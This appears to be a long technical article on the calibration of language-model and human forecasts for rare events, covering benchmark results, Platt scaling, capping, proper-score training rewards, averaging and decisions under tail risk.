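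Dominus reports one result by probability range. Compared with the market, the average forecaster did best where the price was near 50% and worst where it was near 0 or 100%. The difference in adjusted score was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, it was 0.013. This is consistent with a reluctance to give extreme probabilities but doesn't prove it, because forecasters have little room to beat the market at those prices. When a price of 2% is right, the market's expected Brier score is only 0.02, so a forecaster can score much worse than the market but only slightly better.

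Numeric questions could reveal errors in the upper tail that yes-or-no questions miss. About 31% of FutureEval's spring questions were numeric. The bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on the 27 numeric questions that both teams answered, but that sample is too small to conclude much from. Metaculus's system also rejects any numeric forecast that puts almost no probability between the question's lower and upper bounds. Wilson acknowledges that bots therefore avoid the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts, and that these rejections particularly affected weaker models.

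The effect on the ranking could be large. In the measles forecasts that Merrill and colleagues studied, a few absurdly high quantiles were enough to ruin a model's average score. Scores from a contest that rejects the most absurd forecasts don't reflect that kind of failure. The rule is fair because human forecasters face it too, but it makes the numeric results a poor guide to how a model would behave without it.

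The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecaster forecasts. Researchers could use the quantile questions to look for the same overshoots on live events, provided that the organisers score extreme answers instead of discarding them.

For yes-or-no events, the most direct evidence would be how often events happened when successive generations of models gave them less than a 5% chance. A single FutureEval season has too few yes-or-no questions to measure this. The spring season had about 166. If a bot gave less than 5% on a third of them, that would be about 55 forecasts. Even if each of those events really had a 5% chance, there would be a 6% chance that none occurred.

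ForecastBench has more suitable data. Dominus worked with 3,175 resolved market questions, so for about 1,600 of them, one possible outcome was very unlikely according to the market price. That is enough to tell a 1% rate from a 3% rate, if the questions are reasonably independent. A fair test of the models would use only forecasts made without the price, because otherwise their good calibration might come from the market. So far, Lee and colleagues' work on simulated cities shows the clearest trend across models on rare events.

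### Forecasts below 10% on KalshiBench and Prophet Arena

In 2024, researchers observed that language models tended to avoid forecasts below 5%. Such caution can be reasonable, because a model may misunderstand a question. Suppose a model gives 0.1% to every event that seems nearly impossible. If that probability is correct for 99 questions in a hundred, but the model misunderstands the other one and its event really has a 50% chance, the events will happen about 0.6% of the time, six times as often as forecast. Many bot builders now set a minimum and maximum probability for this reason, so the lowest forecasts in a tournament may reflect a builder's limit rather than the model's estimate.

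Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found overconfidence near zero. The paper presents KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the American prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Five models received each question with its rules and gave an answer and a probability. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error (ECE), at 0.120. These are its results at the two ends of the scale:

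| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15.1% | 6 (19%) |
| 20–30% | 42 | 24.8% | 14 (33%) |
| 90–100% | 20 | 94.6% | 14 (70%) |

Events to which Claude assigned a probability below 10% happened more than three times as often as it predicted. If the 36 forecasts were independent and the true rate were 5.4%, seven or more events would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 36%. The table also doesn't distinguish forecasts of 1% from forecasts of 9%.

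The results for the other four models are much harder to interpret. Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. But the prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead. It answered "yes" to 69 questions, yet 299 of its 300 probabilities were 50% or higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "yes" 96 times and gave 257 such probabilities, and the figures for Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 have the same problem. Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agree, with 109 "yes" answers and 123 probabilities of 50% or higher.

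If GPT-5.2's numbers are its confidence in its own answers, it was overconfident, though far less than the reported expected calibration error (ECE) suggests. Its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%. When its confidence was above 90%, it was wrong 28% of the time. Most of its answers were "no", so it probably gave many events too low a probability. But the reported ECE is no reason to think that reasoning made calibration worse, and Metaculus's eight paired tests are better evidence of how reasoning affects forecasts.

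Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gives a more favourable result from the same exchange. The paper highlights five of the 23 models it tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout. These five had ECEs between 0.041 and 0.067, lower than the market's 0.069. Some weaker models had errors of up to 0.2. OpenAI's o3 had the best calibration, and its forecasts below 10% and above 90% were almost always right.

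Forecasts can be "almost always right" and still be poorly calibrated. If o3's forecasts in the lowest range averaged 4% and the events happened 0.5% of the time, nearly all of them would count as right, but the average forecast would be eight times the actual rate.

The two benchmarks differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | KalshiBench | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 300 | 72,136, within 1,367 events |
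| Information the models received | the question and its rules | also recent news and market prices |
| Share about sport | 28% of questions | 76% of events |

The most important difference is probably how much recent information the models had. Claude's training data ended in April 2025, so it had to forecast events in October and November without the intervening six months of news. An event that looked 5% likely in April could have been nearly certain by October. In Prophet Arena, models received a summary of recent news and the market's current prices, and they forecast best when they had both. Their good calibration may come partly from the prices, as on ForecastBench.

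Measured calibration error also depends on the number of questions. On 300 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, which is half of Claude's measured error. Prophet Arena's much larger sample reduces this effect, although its 72,136 questions are far from independent. Many belong to the same event, such as which of 30 basketball teams will win the championship, and only one team can win.

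Two tests can also disagree about the same forecaster because they sort its forecasts differently. KalshiBench looks at what happened after low forecasts and finds them too low. Lee and colleagues looked at events whose true probability was low and found the forecasts too high. Suppose 1,000 events have a 2% chance and another 1,000 have a 40% chance. Grace usually knows which is which, but she mistakes a tenth of each group for the other:

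| How to select the cases | Average forecast | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|
| Events to which Grace gave 2% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Events with a true chance of 2% | 5.8% | 2% |

Her forecasts look almost three times too low in the first row and almost three times too high in the second. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures calibration. Someone deciding whether to trust a 2% forecast needs the first figure, because nobody can select events by their true chance outside a simulation.

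Miscalibration was common among bots in the 2025 FutureEval tournaments, but the results don't show at which probabilities it occurred. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, adjusting the bots' yes-or-no forecasts afterwards to match the observed frequencies improved the average Brier score by 0.016. A systematic error confined to forecasts below 5% could hardly have worsened the average score that much, so most of the miscalibration must have been in forecasts of 5% or higher.

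### Long shots in prediction markets

Many models are given market prices, so errors in the prices of unlikely events can carry over into their forecasts. Gamblers have long tended to pay too much for long shots, such as outsiders in horse races, which researchers call the favourite–longshot bias. In a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 3 cents when the event has a 1% chance. A model that copied this price would forecast 3%, three times the true probability.

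Traders who notice the mistake may have little reason to correct it. To bet against the event, they have to buy a "no" contract for about 97 cents, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Suppose the event has a 1% chance, the question resolves in a year, the exchange pays no interest on the stake, and a savings account pays 4%. The "no" contract is then worth 0.99/1.04 dollars, or about 95 cents, to a trader who cares only about the average return. The price of "yes" could stay near 5 cents, five times the true chance, without offering that trader a better return than the savings account. Fees widen the range of prices that nobody corrects. If an exchange quotes only whole cents, its lowest price for "yes" is 1 cent, even when the chance is one in 10,000.

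*LLM-as-a-Prophet* contains indirect evidence of such overpricing on Kalshi. To test whether forecasts could make money, the researchers simulated betting $1 on each question, choosing whichever of "yes" and "no" looked like better value. When a forecast matches the market price exactly, the two look equally good, and the stated rule buys "yes". Bets based on the market's own forecasts returned an average of 90 cents per dollar (95% interval about 86 to 94 cents). If every price had equalled the true chance, the average would have been close to a dollar.

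A bias towards long shots would produce such a loss, because a contract that costs 2 cents and has a 1% chance of paying a dollar returns on average only 50 cents per dollar spent. Trading costs could also produce it, so the figure alone isn't enough to separate the two causes. The prices of "yes" and "no" can add up to slightly more than a dollar, and an extra cent is a much larger share of a 2-cent price than of a 50-cent one.

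The models' better ECE does not show that they judged long shots better than the market did. A price of 3 cents for a 1% event adds only 2 percentage points to its bin's error, so even if the market severely overpriced long shots, its ECE of 0.069 must come largely from prices nearer the middle. GPT-5 earned the best return of the five highlighted models but still lost money, returning 94 cents per dollar.

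People and models can also misjudge the same unlikely events in the same direction. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by the end of November. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and some experts see no problem with forecasts of AI. But Alexander writes that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to explain by chance. On a subject like that, a model could match the best human forecasters and still give unlikely events much too low a probability.

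## Correcting and training models for rare events

Developers can adjust a model's probabilities after it produces them, or train the model to produce better ones. Both methods rely on data about past outcomes, which is scarce for rare events.

A ForecastBench question from July 2024 shows how much an adjustment can change a small probability. It asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) quotes the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Because the record had stood for 14 years, o3 put the chance of a new one at about 0.13% a week, or about 0.6% for the month. It then allowed for the approaching Paris Olympics and other unknowns, and gave Cielo a 97% chance of keeping the record. That left 3% for a new record, five times the base rate. Alur and colleagues call this hedging. The correction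 in their own forecasting system would turn the 3% into 0.24%, less than half the base rate. The Olympics were a good reason to go above the base rate, but one question can't show by how much.

### Platt scaling

That correction is Platt scaling, which draws a straight line on the scale of log-odds. If *p* is the stated probability and *p′* the corrected one, then

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

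Developers usually choose the slope *a* and the intercept *b* to fit past forecasts and outcomes. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them towards it. The intercept multiplies all the odds by the same factor. With no intercept, three slopes have these effects:

| Stated | Slope 1.5 | Slope √3 (1.73) | Slope 2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 19% | 13% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
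| 5% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.035% | 0.003% |

For small probabilities, *p′* is close to *p* raised to the power *a*, so the correction grows as the forecast shrinks. A slope of 1.5 divides a 10% forecast by about 3, a 1% forecast by 10 and a 0.1% forecast by about 32.

To avoid overfitting their benchmark, Alur and colleagues took their slope of √3 from theoretical work on combining forecasts. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. In hindsight, a slope of 2.27 would have done slightly better. The two slopes give nearly the same Brier score, but √3 turns a 1% forecast into 1 in 2,900, while 2.27 turns it into 1 in 34,000.

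Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Suppose a model's 30% forecasts come true 22% of the time, while its 1% forecasts are already right. A slope of 1.5 corrects the 30% forecasts but makes the 1% forecasts ten times too low. Each corrected 30% forecast lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0066, and each spoiled 1% forecast raises it by only 0.00008, so correcting one 30% forecast offsets spoiling about 80 of the 1% forecasts. Under the log score, the gain is 0.017 and the loss is 0.014, so they nearly cancel. Anyone who fits a slope should therefore at least check it with the log score.

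The outcomes of the lowest forecasts don't help much in checking the slope, because it takes hundreds of outcomes to tell a 1% rate from a 0.1% rate.

Models don't always hedge. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5's lowest forecasts averaged 5.4%, but 19% of the events happened. A slope of 1.5 would have turned 5.4% into about 1.4%, a fourteenth of the actual rate.

Correction tends to improve overall scores. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both statistically significant gains. The gain shrinks when the slope is fitted to different questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted a line to an older question set, the score improved to 0.1104, about half the improvement they got by fitting the line to the benchmark itself.

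Newer bots may also need less correction. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares developers' survey answers with their bots' results in spring 2026. Bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 100% tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30, though this was not significant after adjusting for the 33 features tested.

More flexible corrections need more data. One of these, isotonic regression, corrects forecasts with the merging method used for reliability diagrams, so it can turn the lowest forecasts into exactly zero. If an event with a forecast of zero then happens, the log penalty is infinite. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a calibrator that also reads the text of the question, so it could in principle treat a 1% forecast about an election differently from one about an earthquake. The calibrator outperformed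 models fine-tuned for forecasting.

### Capping forecasts

Capping a bot's forecasts, for instance by raising anything below 1% to 1%, limits the damage from mistakes. Metaculus describes bots that gave near-certain forecasts because they mistook an open question for a settled one. It also describes a developer who lost 80 points on one question because of a bug with units.

In the earlier example, a bot correctly forecasts 0.1% on 99 questions but misreads the hundredth question and gives the same forecast for an event with a 50% chance. Raising every forecast to 1% adds 0.0067 nats to the expected log loss on each of the 99 questions and cuts it by 1.15 nats on the misread one. The average log loss falls from 0.042 to 0.038, even though 99 of the 100 forecasts are now ten times too high.

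The capped bot can no longer forecast 0.1% when that is the true chance. An insurer that asked it about 1,000 independent risks of that size would expect ten claims instead of one, and couldn't use its forecasts to tell those risks from ones ten times as large. Platt scaling makes the loss of detail worse. If a developer applies a slope of 1.5 and then a minimum of 1%, every original forecast below about 4.5% becomes 1%. Catching the misread questions would be a better remedy, because there would then be less need to keep the bot's forecasts away from zero.

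The evidence that caps help in contests is weak. In Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, 39 developers described their bots from autumn 2025, and 29 of them had won prizes. Among the winners, capping correlated at +0.48 with the bot's score. But the sample was small, with seven of the top 15 winners (47%) and four of the other 14 (29%) capping their forecasts. In the spring 2026 survey, the correlation was −0.03 across 41 bots.

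### Proper scores as training rewards

A right-or-wrong reward encourages false certainty, as the section on post-training explained. Developers can avoid this by training on resolved questions with a proper score as the reward. In theory, every proper score leads to the same honest forecast, but these scores differ greatly in how strongly they correct errors in probabilities near zero.

Suppose an event has a true chance *q* of 1%. For a small increase in the log-odds of the forecast *p*, the expected loss changes at the rate

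$$\text{Log: } p-q \qquad\qquad \text{Brier: } 2p(1-p)(p-q)$$

| Forecast | Log | Brier | Log divided by Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.245 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.016 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.0038 | 11 |
| 0.1% | −0.009 | −0.000018 | 500 |

Training lowers the forecast when the value is positive and raises it when the value is negative. For a 0.1% forecast, the Brier score's upward push is 500 times weaker than the log score's. It is also 900 times weaker than the Brier score's push on a 10% forecast, so in a mixed training set the other questions will outweigh it.

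A language model writes its forecast as text, so in practice training depends on the difference in reward between writing "1%" and writing "0.1%". When the true probability is 1%, writing "1%" earns on average 0.00008 more under the Brier score and 0.014 more under the log score. With either score, the training set still needs to include some events that occurred. If it contains 50 questions with a true probability of 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of the events occur and "0.1%" earns the higher reward on every question.

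*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which skill at rare events barely affects the Brier score. Of 100 questions, 50 have a base rate of 50% and 50 have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the other questions has a Brier score of about 0.125. A second forecaster has no skill on the rare events but improves their Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, which gives an overall score of about 0.1. Training on the Brier score would favour the second forecaster.

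The best comparison of rewards is by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved yes-or-no questions about the news, with five different proper scores as the reward. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had shown to drive forecasts to extremes. These are the results on 965 other questions:

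| Reward | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Training helped with every reward, and the log score gave the lowest calibration error. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times each with the log and Brier rewards, the average ECE was 0.043 for log and 0.066 for Brier. The log score's advantage is likely but not certain, because the worst log run had a higher ECE (0.063) than the best Brier run (0.059).

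These results don't establish that the log reward improved the smallest forecasts. Turtel and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten equal bins and gave no separate figures for low probabilities. The events happened 28.5% of the time, so most of the calibration error probably comes from forecasts well above 5%.

The Beta(2,8) reward puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, but the weight peaks at forecasts of 12.5% and falls to none at zero. Below about 1.5%, an error counts for less than it does under the Brier score when both weightings have the same total, so the reward suits events that happen one time in eight better than events that happen one time in a thousand.

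Because the log reward's penalty is infinite at zero, Turtel and colleagues treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% therefore received the same reward, so the reward could not train the model to distinguish between them.

Some ways of setting such a floor reward a forecast of zero. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that a log score with a floor is no longer exactly proper. Suppose the scoring program applies a 0.1% floor only to the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of zero then loses 6.9 nats if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For any event with a true chance below about 0.27%, forecasting zero has a lower expected loss than forecasting the true chance.

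*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score with a 14-billion-parameter model, as did Ye and colleagues in their main experiments. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them at several dates before the outcome. On new questions with several possible answers, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the answer it rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These Brier scores sum the errors for all the answers, so they aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores above. The improvement came partly from better searching and partly from better use of what the model found. For rare events, better searching may matter more, since a news report can show that an event previously given a 1% chance is now likely.

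### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Other researchers reward models for knowing when their answers to factual questions are right. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, compared four kinds of training on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- RLVR rewards only correct answers.
- Rewarding Doubt applies a log score, with a floor, to the confidence the model states.
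- RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), adds a Brier score for stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer.
- Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), their own method, samples several answers to each question. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing.

The table gives the average ECE on four sets of questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
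|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 |
| RLVR | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.133 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

CSR did best on all three models, but the comparison is not quite equal because Yu and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They used the agreement among 16 sampled answers for CSR, RLVR and the original models, and a single number the model stated for the other two methods. RLCR improved calibration on every model but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This resembles Ada's loan forecasts, which were calibrated because they were all the same.

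None of this is easy to apply to rare events. Yu and colleagues used bins 10 percentage points wide and reported no separate results for low probabilities. With 16 samples, the smallest nonzero share an answer can have is 6.25%. CSR also relies on wrong answers differing from one another, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A model trained this way to predict failures of dams that fail 1% of the time would get the most reward by always answering "no".

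RLCR could be adapted more directly, since a model that answers "no" with 99% confidence has given the event a 1% chance. It would still have the Brier score's weakness, however, and switching to a log score could favor deliberately wrong answers over honest ones. Suppose the model's best answer is right half the time. With the log score, giving that answer with 50% confidence gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

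Ma and colleagues avoid this conflict by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, their method cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. To make the training signal less noisy, the method compares the model's confidence partly with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem. This works in mathematics because some attempts succeed and others fail. But if eight attempts all forecast that a dam will hold, they will all be right or all be wrong, so the group provides no more information than one attempt.

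A correction that needs no outcomes would be especially useful for rare events. Tan and colleagues scored answers with the base model, which cut the ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best other methods that need no labelled answers. But their tests also concern factual questions, and the method would not correct a frequency that the base model had learned wrongly.

### Averaging several forecasts

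The same model can give quite different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Averaging removes part of this noise, and because the Brier score is convex, the average forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. Alur and colleagues improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 by averaging ten forecasts, with most of the gain coming from the first five. Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts, which improved the untrained model's score from 0.186 to 0.179.

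For rare events, the way of averaging matters more than these scores suggest. Suppose nine runs say 0.1% and one says 10%:

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0.16% |
| Median | 0.1% |

When one of ten forecasts differs from the rest, the mean is the safest way to combine them if that run found a warning the others missed, but the median is better if it misread the question. Alur and colleagues found almost no difference in overall accuracy, scoring 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median (lower is better). Asking another model to weigh the ten forecasts did worse than taking the mean, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. Letting that model run new searches to settle the disagreements improved the score to 0.1125.

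The median should also help with the absurdly high p90s that Merrill and colleagues found. If each run independently has a 10% chance of producing one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will, which is enough to ruin the mean. Ruining the median would take five or more, and the chance of that is 0.2%. But if the model makes the mistake on every run for certain questions, neither the mean nor the median will help.

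Averaging forecasts has become too common among contest bots for surveys to show much about its value. In autumn 2025, 86% of the prize winners combined several forecasts. In spring 2026, the correlation between averaging and score was −0.19, which could easily be chance.

### Computing base rates

Looking up past cases can correct a mistaken idea of how often something happens, which averaging can't do. In the autumn 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 winners computed base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the other winners, and computing them had a correlation of +0.38 with the score. By spring 2026 that correlation had fallen to +0.02. Checking similar questions or markets, which can serve much the same purpose, had a correlation of +0.34, though this too was not significant after adjustment for multiple tests. One developer quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring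 2026* said that base rates, blended with market and community forecasts, mattered more than clever prompting.

These surveys cover many kinds of questions, and base rates should matter most when a model has little other information. On the rare events in Lee and colleagues' simulated cities, a simple base rate outperformed a third of the models.

Estimating a base rate still requires judgement when the event has never happened in the available data. A common remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one event and one non-event to the count. For 14 years without a new freestyle record, it gives 1/16, or about 6% a year and 0.5% a month, close to o3's figure. A different set of past cases, such as how often swimmers break a given record at an Olympics, could give an estimate several times higher.

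## Relying on model forecasts of rare and serious events

Suppose a town can pay a cost *C* for a precaution that would prevent a loss *L*. On average, the precaution pays for itself if the probability *p* of the loss satisfies

$$pL > C, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost *C* of the precaution, the town should act at any probability above 0.1%. A model forecasts 0.05%, so the town does nothing. If the true probability is 0.5%, the precaution was worth five times its cost, and the town has given up an expected gain of 4*C*.

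This error adds only 0.00002 to the expected Brier score, the same as forecasting 50.45% when the true probability is 50%. Adding that penalty to every ForecastBench market question would lower the index of a forecaster at the superforecasters' level by about 0.004 points.

The opposite mistake, a forecast of 0.5% when the true probability is 0.05%, gets the same Brier penalty but costs the town only an eighth as much as the underestimate. The town loses 0.5*C* by buying a precaution worth half its price. An error that doesn't cross the threshold costs nothing, so a forecast of 5% instead of 0.5% would still have led the town to the right decision. The town therefore mostly needs to know whether the model can tell probabilities above 0.1% from those below it.

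### From a good record to a safe decision

The natural argument for relying on a model's forecasts of rare and serious events is that the model scores well overall, so its small probabilities must be accurate and therefore safe to act on.

The best AI systems roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but other systems do worse. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the ten best bots together almost equalled the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives overall ForecastBench scores of 68.8 for the best specialised systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for standard models. A specialised system's record is therefore not a reason to trust an ordinary chatbot's forecast about a dam.

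Good overall scores do not show that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the organisers chose questions to which experts gave a probability between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and the control group. But Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly. Matching superforecasters is therefore not enough to show that a model is accurate at probabilities like 0.1%, where their own skill is largely unknown.

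Users also have to judge whether their question resembles the ones in the tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two commercial AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Its author, whose political movement is working for such a treaty, rejected both figures because the question seemed too unusual. This objection may well be right, but the author admits that it looks bad to dismiss the forecasts the first time they are unwelcome.

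### Probability and the size of the loss

Even a correct small probability may not be enough to make a safe decision. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. If there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall, the average change is a loss of 1.1%, so betting on a fall makes sense. A trader who bet on the more likely direction would be right nine times out of ten but would lose money on average.

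For disasters, let *X* be the loss and *K* the size above which people call it a disaster. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from disasters as

$$K\,P(X>K)\;+\;\int_K^\infty P(X>x)\,dx$$

The first term treats every disaster as if it only just qualified. The second adds the losses beyond *K*, and a forecast of whether a disaster will happen contains no information about these. Under a power law, the probability of exceeding *x* is proportional to 1/*x<sup>α</sup>*, and the average disaster is *α*/(*α* − 1) times as large as *K*. In the town's case, suppose a disaster is any loss above 1,000*C* and the precaution prevents all of it:

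| Tail | Average loss in a disaster | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster much larger than *K* | 1,000*C* | 0.1% |
| *α* = 2 | 2,000*C* | 0.05% |
| *α* = 1.5 | 3,000*C* | 0.033% |
| *α* = 1.15 | 7,667*C* | 0.013% |

If *α* is 1.5, even the model's mistaken forecast of 0.05% is high enough to justify the precaution. If *α* is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average, and Taleb and colleagues put pandemics and wars in this group. A pandemic's death toll can't exceed the world's population, so the real average is finite, but it depends heavily on events larger than any on record.

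Merrill and colleagues' results on strategy-game forecasts support Taleb's point, because more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but, at long range, did worse at forecasting the full distribution. The researchers also describe an extreme case from Brazil's inflation of the late 1980s. Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A model could make that error and still correctly answer whether prices would double.

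Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never meant their programme to describe the tails of distributions. They consider the two approaches complementary, because better forecasters can catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, based on rough estimates of skill, superforecasters who catch half of real threats raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

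We can use the town's costs to estimate what that difference could be worth. In 100,000 cases with a 0.1% base rate, there would be 100 disasters, each again causing a loss of 1,000*C*. Taking the precaution in every case would just break even. Acting only on the superforecasters' alarms would prevent 50 disasters at a cost of about 16,000*C*, for a net gain of about 34,000*C*, compared with about 19,000*C* for the ordinary forecasters' alarms. But the calculation assumes that skill measured on 10–90% questions carries over to a base rate of 0.1%, which Tetlock and colleagues admit nobody has tested.

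Taleb and colleagues reject the idea that the approaches are complementary. They argue that skill at forecasting whether a threshold will be crossed gives no information about the expected loss beyond it, partly because a change in the distribution can make disasters both rarer and larger. They also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. By the town's rule, it would change only decisions where *C*/*L* lies between 0.15 and 0.17, which are few. Tetlock and colleagues offer a better example, in which a president raises their estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% after warnings in autumn 2019. Many precautions would be worth taking at 10% but not at 1%.

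"No information" is too strong, because the expected loss from disasters is their probability multiplied by their average size. If the forecast probability is ten times too low, the estimated loss will be ten times too low as well, whatever the shape of the tail. Taleb is right that the probability alone isn't enough, and Tetlock and colleagues agree that work on extreme risks needs full distributions and a score, such as the log score, that heavily penalises missing very unlikely events. Taleb and Tetlock disagree, however, about what their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), argues. Tetlock cites it as support for the view that the two approaches are complementary, while Taleb says it argues the opposite.

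### A forecast of 5% and a proof

One forecast that Alexander reports is a useful test case. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow after 88 hours of work (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

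Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 5% chance, a rival gave it 30%, and it happened. The event was six times as likely under the rival's forecast, so its occurrence multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by six. Someone who had trusted both equally should now be 86% confident that the rival had the better estimate. Someone who had thought the 5% forecast ten times as likely to be right should still favour it, with 62.5% confidence.

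A likelihood ratio of six in favour of the forecaster who said 30% doesn't show that 5% was wrong, because one in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen. Each time both forecasters give the same numbers and nothing happens, the evidence favours the 5% forecaster by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, so six such cases would cancel the ratio. The comparison is also fair only if the rival gave the 30% in advance and we count the rival's other forecasts, because after a surprise we can usually find somebody who predicted it.

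The same event is stronger evidence against a much lower forecast. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Suppose a user was 90% confident that 0.05% was correct and thought the chance was otherwise 5%. After the proof, that confidence should fall to about 8%. This calculation also needs a correction for selection, since people share forecasts like this because they failed. If users asked 1,000 unrelated questions for which 0.05% was correct, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the events would happen.

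Several other cases add to the evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, and cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher didn't expect it until about 2054. But these failures are related, because if AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. They are good evidence of a bias about AI progress, but much weaker evidence about the same forecasters' estimates for dams or epidemics.

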